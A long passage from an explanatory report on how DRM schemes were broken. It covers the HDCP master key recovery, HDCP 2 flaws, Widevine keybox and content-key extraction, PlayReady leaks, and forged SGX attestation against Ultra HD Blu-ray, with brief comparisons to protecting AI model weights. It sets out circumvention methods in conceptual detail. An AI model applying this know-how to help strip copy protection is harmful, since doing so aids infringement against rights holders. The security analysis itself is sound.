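| 40 | 29.5% |
| 42 | 77.3% |
| 44 | 94.0% |
| 46 | 98.2% |
| 48 | 99.7% |
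| 50 | 99.9% |

HDCP resembles Blom's scheme, which dates from the 1980s. Rolf Blom recognized from the start that users could pool their keys to recover the table. A larger table would require more users to pool their keys, but each device has to store one number for every row. HDCP's 40 numbers take up 280 bytes. A table that could withstand 10,000 opened devices would need about 70 kilobytes in every television, and HDCP devices sell in the millions.

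### The warnings of 2001

On 9 May 2001, little more than a year after the first specification, a student named Scott Crosby outlined the attack in *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses* (Crosby, 2001). He looked only at how devices authenticate each other, saying he was unqualified to judge the cryptography, and warned that he might have made a stupid mistake. He concluded that keys from forty sufficiently different devices would break the system completely, and that each new key before then would roughly double the number of keys an attacker could forge.

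Irwin (2001), in *Four Simple Cryptographic Attacks on HDCP*, reached the same result that summer without assuming that anyone would open a device. The shared total has only 56 bits, so an attacker could record a few seconds of video and try every possible value by computer. It would take 1,600 such searches, covering forty connections on each of forty chosen devices, to reveal the whole system. Irwin thought HDCP might last only a few years and would probably fail after everyone had committed to it. He estimated that an attacker would need about 73 randomly chosen devices on average, but the larger sample by Crosby and colleagues showed that this was too high.

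Crosby and four other researchers presented the full paper in November 2001. The specification did not explain how the authority generated its keys, but the researchers proved that this made no difference, because any method that always gives both ends the same total must be equivalent to a table like the one above.

They also listed ways to obtain forty keys. An attacker could extract them from forty devices or forty video programs, or buy them. A licensed manufacturer could get 10,000 keys for $16,000, and at that rate forty would cost $64. The researchers recommended replacing HDCP with standard cryptography and estimated that a secure version would fit in under 30,000 gates, three times the designers' limit.

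The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson had also found weaknesses in HDCP, but did not publish them because of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law against circumventing copy protection. In a statement accompanying his paper with colleagues, Crosby wrote that he did not expect to analyse more such schemes unless the DMCA changed.

Digital Content Protection LLC published a revised specification, *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, in April 2003, and the weak key agreement stayed in use. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* that, as far as he could tell, the 2001 paper had not changed Hollywood's plans in five years. He predicted in Princeton CITP's *HDCP* that somebody would eventually recover and publish the master secrets. He thought the designers had probably chosen the weaker scheme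 knowingly, though he had no definite proof.

### The key appears

On 13 September 2010 somebody posted the 40 × 40 table on the text-sharing site Pastebin, with instructions for making device keys from it. Intel confirmed on 16 September that the key was genuine, as Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* reported. An Intel spokesman told CNET, in a statement that TechSpot quoted, that the company could use it to make working device keys. Intel did not know who had posted it or how they had got it.

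Most of the press reported that the HDCP master key had leaked, and Silicon UK said in its headline that it had been stolen. Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) described it as cracked, which turned out to be right.

segher and Wanda (2024) described in *The Master Key* how they had derived the key from public sources and cheap hardware. They gave the talk on 28 December 2024 at the annual hacker congress where fail0verflow had presented the PlayStation 3's flaws in 2010. segher, a member of fail0verflow, had worked out how to calculate the PlayStation 3's private keys. Bushing, another speaker at the 2010 talk, bought most of the hardware for the HDCP work.

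segher first found a device's key pair in a manufacturer's firmware update, then another, and eventually seven, eight or nine. The group considered getting the rest from Mac laptops but could not easily extract them.

Graphics cards were easier. Wanda had been studying Nvidia's chips for nouveau, a project to write an open-source driver for them. On the cards the group chose, a separate memory chip held the HDCP key in encrypted form, and a security unit inside the graphics chip decrypted it at start-up. The unit contained 63 secrets that were the same in every chip and one number unique to each chip. Nvidia did not use the unique number to protect the HDCP key, so breaking one card was enough to break all of them.

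Ordinary programs could not read the security unit's secrets, but they could calculate with them and check whether the chip accepted the result, which was enough to work the secrets out. Nvidia had already fixed the flaw in its next generation of chips, so the group could use only one cheap card and two motherboard chipsets.

Bushing ordered about 45 cards from the online shop Newegg. When he returned them, the shop refunded their price on the day of the return, which had risen, so the group made money. If every card had its own key, the group had 52 to 54 key pairs, slightly more than the number needed for near certainty according to the 2001 paper.

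The group worried that someone might use the finished table to identify the devices whose keys it was built from, so segher put random numbers in every part of the table that the keys did not determine. WikiLeaks declined to publish the result, so the group posted it anonymously.

This history comes from the speakers' own account, given fourteen years later. The account is consistent with the mathematics and does not require an insider, since others could have obtained the master key even if Intel had kept its own copy secure.

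### Why revocation could not help

HDCP defends against leaked device keys through revocation. The authority keeps a list of revoked public numbers, and a player must refuse to send protected video to any screen whose number is on the list. Revocation works when the attacker has a few stolen keys and cannot make more, and it still works for some other systems, such as Widevine.

With the master key, an attacker whose public number is on the revocation list can pick another number and calculate its private key. Each public number has twenty ones in forty binary digits, so there are about 138 billion to choose from. A manufacturer of unlicensed boxes could give each box a different number, and a player could not tell these from the numbers the authority issued.

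The authority could have signed the genuine public numbers so that players would reject invented ones. Crosby and colleagues considered this in 2001 and concluded that it would accomplish very little. Genuine public numbers travel openly over the cable, and anyone with the master key can calculate the matching private keys. An unlicensed box could then imitate a real television, and revoking that television's number would also block its owner. An eavesdropper on the cable could calculate the secret that encrypts the video from the two devices' public numbers and the master key, without a number of its own.

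Irwin had called the revocation list virtually useless for a slightly different reason. Revoking an opened device stops it from receiving video, but its key still counts towards the forty needed to recover the master key.

Intel could not replace the master key either without cutting off every HDCP device already in people's homes.

### Law, licences and a €200 circuit board

After the leak, Intel relied on the cost of hardware, the law and its licensees to protect HDCP. Its spokesman said in Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* that the company did not believe anyone could use the key in software. Boing Boing's *Intel threatens lawsuits against HDCP jailbreakers* (2010) quotes him warning that Intel and others would sue anyone who built a circumvention device. He also told CNET that several hundred licensees would continue to use HDCP.

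The cost argument failed within fifteen months. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011) reports that Tim Güneysu and Benno Lomb, a final-year student working on his degree thesis, built a device that sat between a Blu-ray player and a screen and decrypted the video as it passed. They used an off-the-shelf board with an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip Huang had used on the first Xbox, and the materials cost about €200.

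Güneysu thought pirates would have little use for the device because they had simpler methods. Video on the cable is uncompressed, so a pirate would have to record about 373 megabytes per second (1920 × 1080 pixels at three bytes per pixel and 60 frames per second) and then compress it again. Copying the compressed film from the disc avoids both steps.

Andrew Huang found another use for the key in December 2011. Bunnie Studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* describes a box that displays text, such as Twitter messages, over a protected television programme. The box reads the two public numbers as the devices exchange them, calculates the shared total from the master key, and runs its own copy of the cipher in step with the player's. It then replaces selected encrypted pixels with its own. The television accepts them because HDCP doesn't check whether anyone has altered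 the picture. Strict checking would require better cables, because cheap ones cause many small errors that viewers never notice.

Huang's device never decrypted the film, so he argued that it could not violate the DMCA. He also argued that a legitimate commercial use for the master key would make it harder for courts to treat the key itself as a circumvention tool. The device needed a genuine player and screen, and could not create an HDCP connection by itself.

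Huang and the cryptographer Matthew Green later challenged the DMCA in court. According to FindLaw, the first court thought Huang's claim unlikely to succeed and refused him an injunction. In August 2024 an appeals court rejected the argument that the law violates free speech (Chauvet and Nashin, 2024, *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*).

Felten forecast the consequences most accurately. In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, he called HDCP a "dead letter" as security but expected mainstream manufacturers to keep buying licences, because he saw HDCP mainly as a tool for shaping the electronics market. Five years later, Digital Content Protection had more than 550 licensees, and film studios still required HDCP in many distribution contracts.

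### HDCP 2

The next version replaced the additions with standard cryptography. Green's *Reposted* (Cryptography Engineering, 2012) explains how it works and what its designers got wrong. Each screen has an ordinary public and private key pair and a certificate signed by the licensing authority. The player checks the certificate, confirms that the authority has not revoked it, and sends the screen a random secret encrypted with the screen's public key.

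Extracting keys from more screens does not help an attacker forge a new certificate, because the authority keeps the signing key and the device keys no longer depend on a common table. The attacker can use only the extracted keys, so revocation works again.

Green found a flaw in the way devices remember each other. To avoid repeating the slow public-key step, they reuse the random secret, *K*. Some screens have nowhere safe to store it, so the screen encrypts *K* with a fixed internal key and gives the result to the player. The encryption combines *K* with a scrambling value *P* by exclusive-or:

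*c* = *P* ⊕ *K*

*P* depends on the screen's internal key and on a number that the player chooses. HDCP 2 does not check that the player is genuine, so an attacker who has recorded *c* can pose as a player, choose the same number again, and submit *c* as the new secret. The screen returns

*P* ⊕ *c* = *P* ⊕ *P* ⊕ *K* = *K*

The attacker can then decrypt the recorded video. GliGli recovered a key stream on the Xbox 360 using the same property of exclusive-or. Martin Kaiser confirmed Green's attack on a Samsung television and a phone.

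The second flaw was in the test of whether the screen was nearby. The screen had to answer a challenge within seven milliseconds, to prevent anyone from relaying video to a distant screen over the internet. Slow screens could use a variant in which they calculated the answer before the clock started. The messages used to agree on a variant were not authenticated, so an attacker could make the player use the slow variant and the screen the normal one, then take as long as necessary to get the answer. Alon Ziv of Discretix had found this flaw earlier.

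Green withdrew his post for three weeks to give manufacturers time to fix their products. Digital Content Protection then published version 2.2, which seemed to him to fix both flaws, at least in new devices.

### Boxes that strip the protection

Studios required HDCP 2.2 for films in ultra-high definition (4K), but many people owned 4K televisions that supported only the old version, so manufacturers sold converters. OSNews describes one from the retailer Monoprice that accepts video protected by HDCP 2.2 and outputs it with HDCP 1.4.

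A box needs a valid certificate to accept HDCP 2.2 video, but it does not need to break the new cryptography. If it outputs the video with HDCP 1.4, anyone with the 2010 master key can decrypt that output. The Bochum researchers warned in 2011 that compatibility with old devices would preserve the weakness after HDCP 2 arrived.

The Chinese company LegendSky sold boxes of this kind under the name HDFury. According to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection “Stripper”*, the first ones shipped in early November 2015, a few days before pirated 4K copies of Netflix and Amazon programmes began to appear. The timing suggests that the pirates may have used these boxes, but TorrentFreak reported that it was still unclear how they had made the copies.

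Warner Bros. and Digital Content Protection sued LegendSky on 31 December 2015. They said that all three HDFury devices they tested sent out unencrypted video. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims* reports that LegendSky countersued for defamation and monopolisation. The company said that its boxes only converted the video to an older version of HDCP, which it believed the DMCA allowed. TechRaptor reported that the parties settled, so the court did not rule on that question.

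Another seller, Ace Deal, agreed to pay $5.2 million and stop selling such devices, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016). Tom's Hardware's *Warner Bros, Intel File DMCA Suit Over HDCP Crack Devices* describes an earlier suit against an American seller of video converters, about two years after the master key appeared. These cases could put pressure on sellers, but could not remove the master key from the internet or disable boxes people already owned.

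| Version | Event | Date | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP 1 | Master key published | September 2010 | About 10 years |
| HDCP 1 | Video decrypted with a €200 device | November 2011 | About 11 years |
| HDCP 2.1 | Recovery of the stored secret published | August 2012 | Uncertain |
| HDCP 2.2 | HDFury boxes on sale | November 2015 | 3 years 3 months |

These times run from each version's introduction because the first product's sale date is uncertain. The ten years for HDCP 1 overstate how long it kept video from determined owners. A commenter on Huang's post wrote that, before anyone published the master key, people had built devices that removed the encryption using the licensed decryption chips in ordinary televisions and monitors.

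## Widevine key extraction

Widevine, which Google acquired in 2010, protects streamed video in Chrome, Firefox, Android phones and many televisions. Most popular streaming services use it, including Netflix and Disney+. Zhao's *Wideshears*, a 2021 study of Widevine on one of Google's phones, cites figures from Widevine's website of five billion devices and 82 billion licences a quarter.

A Widevine device needs a key from a server before it can play a film, so the server's operator can refuse a device whose secrets have leaked, or send it lower-quality video. HDCP devices, by contrast, have to authenticate each other without outside help.

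### Three security levels

Widevine's levels differ in how much of the work happens inside a trusted execution environment. Custodio (2025), in *Revisiting Widevine L3*, sets them out as follows:

| Level | Decryption | Processing of the decrypted video |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Trusted environment | Trusted environment |
| L2 | Trusted environment | Ordinary software |
| L3 | Ordinary software | Ordinary software |

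On phones, the trusted environment is usually TrustZone, a feature of ARM processors that lets the processor switch between an ordinary state and a secure state. Programs in the ordinary state, including Android itself, cannot read the secure state's memory. Android does not use L2.

L3 serves devices without suitable hardware, including those running most desktop browsers, and phones whose owners have tampered with the system. It has to hide its keys in a program that the owner can read. Google obfuscates the code to make it hard to follow and uses white-box cryptography, which merges a key into large tables so that the key never appears by itself. Streaming services are supposed to send high-definition video only to L1 devices.

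### From the keybox to the film

Google shows the full protocol only to partners who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, reconstructed it from four Android phones. The L1 program turned out to be easier to read than the L3 one, because it had no obfuscation and still contained debugging messages. The researchers learned the protocol from L1 and then recognised the same steps in L3. They run as follows:

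1. A 128-byte record called the keybox identifies the device. It contains a device ID and a 128-bit device key, which is the root of trust. On L1 phones the manufacturer installs it.
2. The device uses the keybox to ask a provisioning server for a certificate. The server sends back a 2048-bit RSA private key, encrypted for that device, which stores it for later. This usually happens once.
3. When the user starts a film, the device downloads the encrypted video and asks a licence server for the key. It signs the request with its RSA key and includes details such as the phone model and Widevine version. The server replies with a fresh session key that only this RSA key can decrypt.
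4. The reply also contains the content keys that decrypt the video. The device unlocks them with keys that it derives from the session key. Each content key comes with a lifetime and a list of permitted uses.

The process resembles key release, with the device's certificate in place of a signed measurement of its software. An attacker gains something different at each step:

| Key | What an attacker can do with it | What stops the attacker |
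|---|---|---|
| Keybox | Obtain new certificates for that device | Revoking the keybox |
| Device RSA key | Request licences as that device and read the replies | Revoking the certificate |
| Session key | Unlock the content keys in one reply | The next reply has a new session key |
| Content key | Decrypt one film at one resolution | Nothing, once the attacker has the file |

The content key is enough to pirate a film. In *WideLeak*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque found that the services they tested gave all subscribers the same key for a given film and resolution. The key's lifetime does not prevent copying, because it restricts only software that obeys it. Pirates need the other keys to copy the next film.

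### Faults in a software cipher

In January 2019 the researcher David Buchanan tweeted that he had broken L3 in Chrome on Linux using differential fault analysis, a well-known technique. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Google Mending Another Crack in Widevine* (2020), he released no code that others could use before Google fixed the problem. He never published the details.

The attacker runs the cipher several times on the same input, disturbs one step each time, and compares the wrong outputs with the right one. Suppose that the last step of a cipher looks up a hidden digit in a public table and adds a secret key digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum:

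| Hidden digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table entry | 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The correct output is 8. When the attacker raises the hidden digit by one, the output becomes 3. The cipher added the same key both times, so the change comes from the table alone. It is a rise of 5, since 8 + 5 = 13, which ends in 3. The table rises by 5 from one column to the next only after columns 0, 2, 5 and 8, so the hidden digit must be one of these.

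Another fault raises the hidden digit by 2, and the output becomes 1, a rise of 3. The only one of the four candidates that fits is 5, because its entry is 1 and the entry two columns later is 4. The key digit is therefore 8 − 1 = 7. Real ciphers work on bytes, and the attacker usually doesn't know the exact size of each fault, so the real attack needs more faults.

Gaasedelen needed millions of restarts to time his faults on the Xbox One, but the owner of a PC can run L3 in a simulated processor, stop it at any instruction and make it skip the next one. Felipe Custodio of the security company Neodyme used fault analysis on an Android version of L3, and parts of the key appeared after fewer than ten faults.

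Google's next desktop version hid an RSA key instead. In October 2020 Tomer Hadad published a browser extension containing that key, which was the same on all Windows devices. Google promised to renew its code protection. Hadad told KrebsOnSecurity that the weakness was "not a bug but an inevitable flaw" of using software, which was why L3 did not get the best video quality. Google could replace the key, but the new one would still have to be in software on the owner's computer.

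### A 2013 phone that still worked

Patat, Sabt and Fouque attacked L3 on Google's Nexus 5, a phone from 2013, without working through its obfuscated code. That code has to unscramble the keybox before using it, and on the Nexus 5 it freed the memory without erasing the keybox. Every keybox has the same layout, so the researchers could recognize it in the freed memory.

Google patched the flaw and registered it as CVE-2021-0639. Patat and colleagues gave Google the extracted keys so that it could revoke them. The Nexus 5 did not get the patch because it no longer received updates. Its last official Android version was 6.0.1.

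Patat and colleagues then tested whether ten streaming apps would still serve this phone. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to give it a certificate, which implied that the phone was on a revocation list. The other seven played protected video, though Amazon Prime Video used its own protection software in place of the phone's L3. From the remaining six, including Netflix and Hulu, they obtained unprotected copies that played on a PC without an account.

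The copies had a resolution of 960 × 540, which is a quarter of the pixels of full HD and a sixteenth of those of 4K. Every service whose keys the researchers could examine encrypted each resolution with a different key, and the phone received only the keys for the low resolutions.

Netflix, myCanal and Salto did not encrypt their audio. Netflix had hidden the download addresses but had not realised that this left the audio unencrypted. Anyone who found an address could use it without an account for about twelve hours.

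Google can revoke a phone, but a streaming service may still send it keys. Manufacturers often stopped updating phones after about three years, but customers kept them longer. A service that strictly follows Google's rules therefore turns away paying subscribers.

### New devices on demand

Custodio's work in 2025 showed a more general problem with revoking L3 devices. Neodyme's *Diving into the depths of Widevine L3* explains that L3 on Android creates a keybox the first time it runs, instead of receiving one at the factory. The software makes up a device identity and seals it with the phone vendor's key. Anyone with that key can create new keyboxes, so blocking individual ones achieves nothing. Intel had the same problem after the HDCP master key became public.

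Google could revoke every vendor key that the old software used, but people with older devices would then lose protected video altogether. Custodio studied a version from April 2018, and Google has since changed the keybox cryptography. Custodio doubted that publishing the work would have any practical effect, since others were already distributing L3 content keys.

### Inside Qualcomm's trusted environment

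Zhao attacked L1 on a Pixel 4 XL, whose trusted environment comes from Qualcomm. Widevine's trusted program decrypts pieces of video at Android's request. Each request gives the position of a piece in memory, and the program did not check that the position was within the area set aside for it. Zhao combined this flaw with another that revealed where the program was in memory, and could then read and change the program's data.

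The keybox was in encrypted storage that only the trusted environment could open. Zhao made the Widevine program open the storage and leave the contents where ordinary code could read them, so attacking the encryption was unnecessary.

The attack took much more effort than the L3 ones. Qualcomm's environment has no debugger that outsiders can use, and often the only response was an error code. Zhao could trigger the main flaw within ten minutes of trying, but needed days to trigger it at will. The demonstration recovered the keybox but did not decrypt a film. Patat and colleagues later reconstructed the remaining steps, which are the same for L1 and L3.

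### Televisions and PlayReady

There is little public evidence of L1 keys leaking from televisions and set-top boxes. The programme of the reverse-engineering conference Recon (2025) lists a talk on security failures around Widevine and PlayReady, Microsoft's rival system. The talk covers a smart-TV platform that uses TrustZone, among other cases, and the speakers suggest that hardware keys may be easier to get than people expect. Custodio also mentions obtaining an L1 keybox, "though not the way one might think", but gives no details. The speakers and Custodio are probably well informed, but others cannot check these hints.

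The evidence is better for PlayReady, whose SL2000 level corresponds roughly to software protection and SL3000 to hardware protection. In June 2024 a Microsoft engineer reported a crash on a public forum and attached a 771-megabyte file. According to Packet Storm, the file contained more than 260 files of internal PlayReady code, including parts of Microsoft's obfuscation system, Warbird.

The research lab Security Explorations describes its attack on the software level on Windows on its page *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*. heise online's *Researcher extracts DRM key from Microsoft and downloads Netflix movies* reports that none of the five services tested on Windows (Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, HBO Max, Canal+ and Sky Showtime) required hardware protection, which would have blocked the attack. According to the researcher, Windows 10 did not support hardware protection, so requiring it would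 have excluded all Windows 10 users.

In the summer of 2025, PlayReady SL3000 certificates, which protect the highest-quality video, including 4K, appeared on GitHub. TorrentFreak reported that Microsoft had asked GitHub, which it owns, to remove them. Red Hot Cyber took the request as confirmation that the certificates were genuine, and wrote that their original source was unknown. Microsoft's *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority* states that it can revoke certificates whenever necessary. If genuine devices share a leaked certificate, revoking it stops those devices too.

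### Copying the output

An owner can also copy the film or its soundtrack after decryption, without extracting the keys. In *Now Playing in Plaintext*, Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues (2026) ran a hypervisor underneath Windows on PCs and copied the decrypted audio on its way to the sound hardware. This worked for Netflix in Chrome, with Widevine L1 running in an Intel enclave, and in Edge, with PlayReady SL3000.

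The researchers accurately call this a full bypass of the audio protection, but they did not obtain keys or video, which reaches the screen by a different route protected by HDCP. Extending the protected route to the sound hardware would make every existing sound device obsolete. The researchers told the vendors in September 2025 and were still waiting for a response in June 2026. Ruytenberg and colleagues also list L1 as having no known vulnerabilities, which overlooks Zhao's work.

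On desktops with L3, the video is exposed as well. In *Defective by Design* (presented in August 2026), Roudot and Sabt intercepted what Widevine returns to the browser. Widevine returns the audio decrypted but still compressed, so it can be copied without loss. In one common configuration, it returns the video the same way. Otherwise, it returns decoded frames, which Roudot and Sabt could compress again with negligible loss. In *Narrowbeer* (2025), they had repeatedly used one licence for playback on different desktop devices, although Google describes licences as specific to the device that requests them.

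| Target | Event | Date | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 in desktop browsers, after the 2019 fix | Hadad's extension | October 2020 | Less than 21 months |
| L3 on the Nexus 5 | Keybox recovered | 2021 | About 8 years |
| L1 on the Pixel 4 XL | Keybox recovered | May 2021 | 19 months |
| PlayReady SL3000 | Certificates published | Summer 2025 | Uncertain |

The eight years for the Nexus 5 are weak evidence of how long its protection held, because the DMCA exposed researchers to lawsuits for this kind of work until officials widened an exemption in October 2018, and pirates had no reason to publish what they found.

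### How Google and the services respond

Limiting resolution by security level is probably the most useful defence, because it reduces the value of the keys that are easiest to extract. Google's *How to determine if Android device is security Level 1*, which covers an earlier generation of Widevine, already lists a status for L3 devices that means "standard definition only". Enforcement has been weaker on PCs, where people obtained high-definition Netflix video with L3 by changing the list of formats that the player requested. Patat and colleagues did not know whether the same would work on Android.

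Revocation is most precise against L1, where each device has its own keybox from the factory. A leaked key also tends to be detected when someone uses it. Ruytenberg and colleagues point out that a licence request identifies the device, so a service can mark the video it sends and trace a pirated copy back to its source.

Google renews the Android version of Widevine about once a year. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, content owners can refuse PlayReady devices that have not updated recently. Renewal works well in browsers, which update themselves, but cannot reach phones like the Nexus 5.

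The companies also have code removed from the internet. In November 2020 Google sent GitHub a takedown notice covering Hadad's extension and all copies of it. TorrentFreak (2022) reported that in January 2022 the American film industry's trade association asked GitHub to remove a set of programs named as tools for making 4K copies from Disney+, Netflix and Amazon. The owner of OnlyFans, a subscription video site, sent a similar request in April 2025. Such notices make the programs harder to find for a while, but companies have to keep sending them, which suggests that replacements appear.

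### Pirated films and paying subscribers

Widevine has mostly failed to keep individual films off pirate sites. TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* says that the content Widevine is supposed to protect ends up there "almost without exception". One person with a content key can upload a film, and revoking the compromised device afterwards does not remove the film.

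DRM may have protected 4K video better than lower resolutions. In 2020 two readers of KrebsOnSecurity argued about where pirated 4K films came from. One said that pirates decrypted the original files with Widevine devices. The other looked through recent releases and found that many 4K Netflix films were labelled as recordings of the screen output, while most copies in ordinary high definition were labelled as direct downloads. Pirates write these labels themselves, and the sample was informal. If the labels were accurate, L1 or its equivalents still forced pirates to record 4K video by exploiting weaknesses in HDCP, which was more awkward than downloading it. The programs that the film industry complained about in 2022 suggest that this protection later failed for at least some services.

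The services have done well regardless. Netflix passed 200 million subscribers in January 2021, three months after Hadad published the Windows key. Hadad had called obfuscation "in a way, pointless". Another reader disagreed, arguing that PC games need protection only for the few months when they earn most of their money, and that legal streaming on ordinary computers would not exist without obfuscation.

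Google can contain a leak by replacing a browser's key or cutting off an L1 device whose key has leaked, and a pirate then needs another key to copy the next film. Subscribers pay for a growing catalogue, so a leaked film is only part of what the service sells, whereas a developer of closed AI models would lose its whole product if one set of weights leaked.

It is harder to say how much of the income depends on Widevine, because studio contracts generally require DRM and there is no large film service without it to compare against. Pirated copies were available throughout the years of growth, so many subscribers were evidently paying for convenience.

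## Ultra HD Blu-ray in Intel enclaves

Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc format, had stricter rules than streaming to PCs. A PC could play the discs only after its processor had proved to a server that the player was running inside an enclave. Vendors now use a similar check before releasing the keys that protect closed AI weights on customers' servers.

### The first scheme

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protected the first high-definition discs, both Blu-ray and HD DVD. Every licensed player held a set of device keys. As with Widevine's L3, the owner of a PC could read a player program's keys in memory.

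In December 2006 a hacker called muslix64 released a program that decrypted HD DVDs for anyone who supplied the keys. Schneier reported in *Blu-ray Cracked* that the same person had broken Blu-ray a month later.

Once a player's AACS keys leaked, studios could press new discs that those keys would not open. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) called this key blacklisting and argued that its value depended on how quickly each leaked key was blacklisted. By 18 May 2007 the keys had been renewed once, and hackers had already broken the new ones.

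### How a disc excludes one player

Ultra HD discs use AACS 2, whose designers never published a specification. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues published the first public description in 2022 in *SoK*, a paper better known as SGX.Fail. They found that AACS 2 excludes players in much the same way as the first version.

Suppose there are eight players, numbered 1 to 8 and grouped in a tree, first in pairs and then in fours. To exclude player 3, the studio encrypts the disc's main key with a key for "everyone except 3". Player 1 must be able to calculate that key, but player 3 must not.

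Player 1 stores three keys for the whole tree: "everyone except 5–8", "everyone except 3–4" and "everyone except 2". A one-way function turns the key for a branch into the keys for the smaller branches inside it, so player 1 can derive "everyone except 3" from "everyone except 3–4". Player 3 stores "everyone except 5–8", "everyone except 1–2" and "everyone except 4", and cannot derive "everyone except 3" from any of them. Each player also stores two keys for its own group of four and one for its pair, for a total of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

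The player that van Schaik and colleagues examined had one of the 2^22 (about 4.2 million) places in a tree. The same sum gives 22 + 21 + … + 1 = 253 keys, the number they found.

Unlike with HDCP, pooling keys from several excluded players does not reveal a master key. But a disc cannot change after it leaves the factory, so an excluded player can still decrypt every disc pressed before its exclusion. The discs show that the licensing body excluded 45 players between versions 61 and 70 of the exclusion list, and had added a single block of 1,000 by version 72.

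### Releasing the keys to an enclave

*CyberLink's PowerDVD certified for 4K* (Advanced Television, December 2016) reported that PowerDVD was the first program certified to play Ultra HD discs. It relied on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which creates enclaves inside ordinary PC processors. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security engineer's blog, SGX was designed for desktop DRM, with the machine's owner as the attacker. A PowerDVD moderator wrote on CyberLink's forum in 2021 that the disc licence required hardware-enforced protection and that SGX was the only kind available.

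PowerDVD came without any AACS 2 keys and had to download them. According to van Schaik and colleagues, it worked as follows:

1. PowerDVD starts a small enclave that fetches keys. The processor calculates a hash of the enclave's code and starting data, called its measurement.
2. The enclave has the processor produce a report containing the measurement and the identity of the enclave's developer. The processor signs the report for the quoting enclave, a program by Intel that runs on the same machine.
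3. The quoting enclave turns the report into a quote and signs it with the machine's attestation key. Intel issued this private key when the owner first set up SGX. The PC stores it in encrypted form, and only the quoting enclave should be able to decrypt it.
4. CyberLink's server receives the quote and forwards it to Intel's attestation service. Intel checks the signature and returns a status. The best status means that the machine has fixes for all known flaws, and "group out of date" means that it is missing at least one.
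5. If CyberLink accepts the status, its server sends an encrypted package with the device keys. The enclave decrypts the package and stores the keys for CyberLink's other enclaves. The package also unlocks the code of the enclave that decrypts discs, so an owner cannot read that program before passing attestation.
6. When the owner inserts a disc, PowerDVD proves to the drive that it is a licensed player, reads the disc's identity number, and calculates the film's key with the help of the tree.

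### What a stolen attestation key can claim

Anyone with an attestation key can sign a statement containing any measurement, so an ordinary program on a computer without SGX can pass as CyberLink's enclave.

Intel's signature scheme makes the theft worse. To protect customers' privacy, it shows only that some processor in a large group produced a signature. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018), which describes how to steal such a key, notes that the thief can impersonate any machine in the group. In the scheme's most private mode, nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same chip, so quotes from a stolen key look like those of ordinary customers. *CacheOut* (2020) concludes that one compromised key breaches the security of the whole SGX ecosystem. Each machine has its own attestation key, but stealing any one of them exposes a service that trusts them all, just as it would if the machines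 shared a single key.

### The attack on PowerDVD

Van Schaik and colleagues used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract an attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor of the Skylake generation, the first with SGX. To save time, processors start working with data before they finish checking whether an instruction may read it. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can use these traces to recover the data by timing later reads.

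Foreshadow exposes any enclave data in the cache. The owner's operating system can load an enclave's data into the cache by moving its memory out and back in, even when the enclave is not running, so the enclave's developer has no defence.

Intel had a fix for Foreshadow in 2018, but PowerDVD still accepted machines that Intel reported as out of date. The researchers ran CyberLink's key-fetching program outside SGX and signed its attestation quote with the stolen attestation key. CyberLink's server accepted the quote as genuine and sent the keys.

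With these keys and a modified version of VLC, a free video player, they played an unaltered Ultra HD disc on a Linux computer without SGX. AACS 2 itself seemed well designed to them, and they blamed the failure on its reliance on SGX.

A disc player's keys open every disc pressed before the licensing body excludes them. Unmitigated Risk understates their value when it argues that attackers had little to gain from breaking SGX on a desktop because doing so yielded only one DRM key or one video stream.

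### Why patched flaws stayed open

Intel fixes SGX flaws by updating microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. Windows can load microcode updates, but the processor derives its attestation keys before Windows starts, so these updates cannot restore a machine's trusted status. On PCs like these, the fix has to come in a BIOS update, a new version of the motherboard's start-up software. The motherboard maker has to test and publish the update for each product, and the owner has to install it by hand, at some risk of damaging the machine.

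Van Schaik and colleagues collected about 173,000 microcode updates from six manufacturers' websites and looked for the first fix of each of six major SGX flaws on each product. Half the products had a fix within about 52 days of a flaw becoming public. The median was 25 days at HP and 125 at Lenovo. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never received a fix. Nobody knows how many owners installed the released fixes. By contrast, Microsoft released Windows updates for half the flaws within a week.

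The paper's survey lists eight flaws that Intel had to patch on Skylake processors between 2018 and 2022, and a ninth, in 2023, that it left unpatched because support for those chips had ended. The survey also includes VoltPillager, a 2021 attack that manipulates the processor's voltage from outside. Intel did not design SGX to withstand this attack, although a PC's owner can reach the voltage wiring as easily as an Xbox One's owner can.

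Intel was also slow to stop trusting vulnerable machines. Researchers told it about a flaw called ÆPIC Leak in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to withdraw trust from unpatched machines by 7 March 2023, to give manufacturers time to update. According to SGX.Fail, the website for the paper *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines after the researchers contacted it, but left popular desktops and servers until January 2023.

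### Patch or revoke

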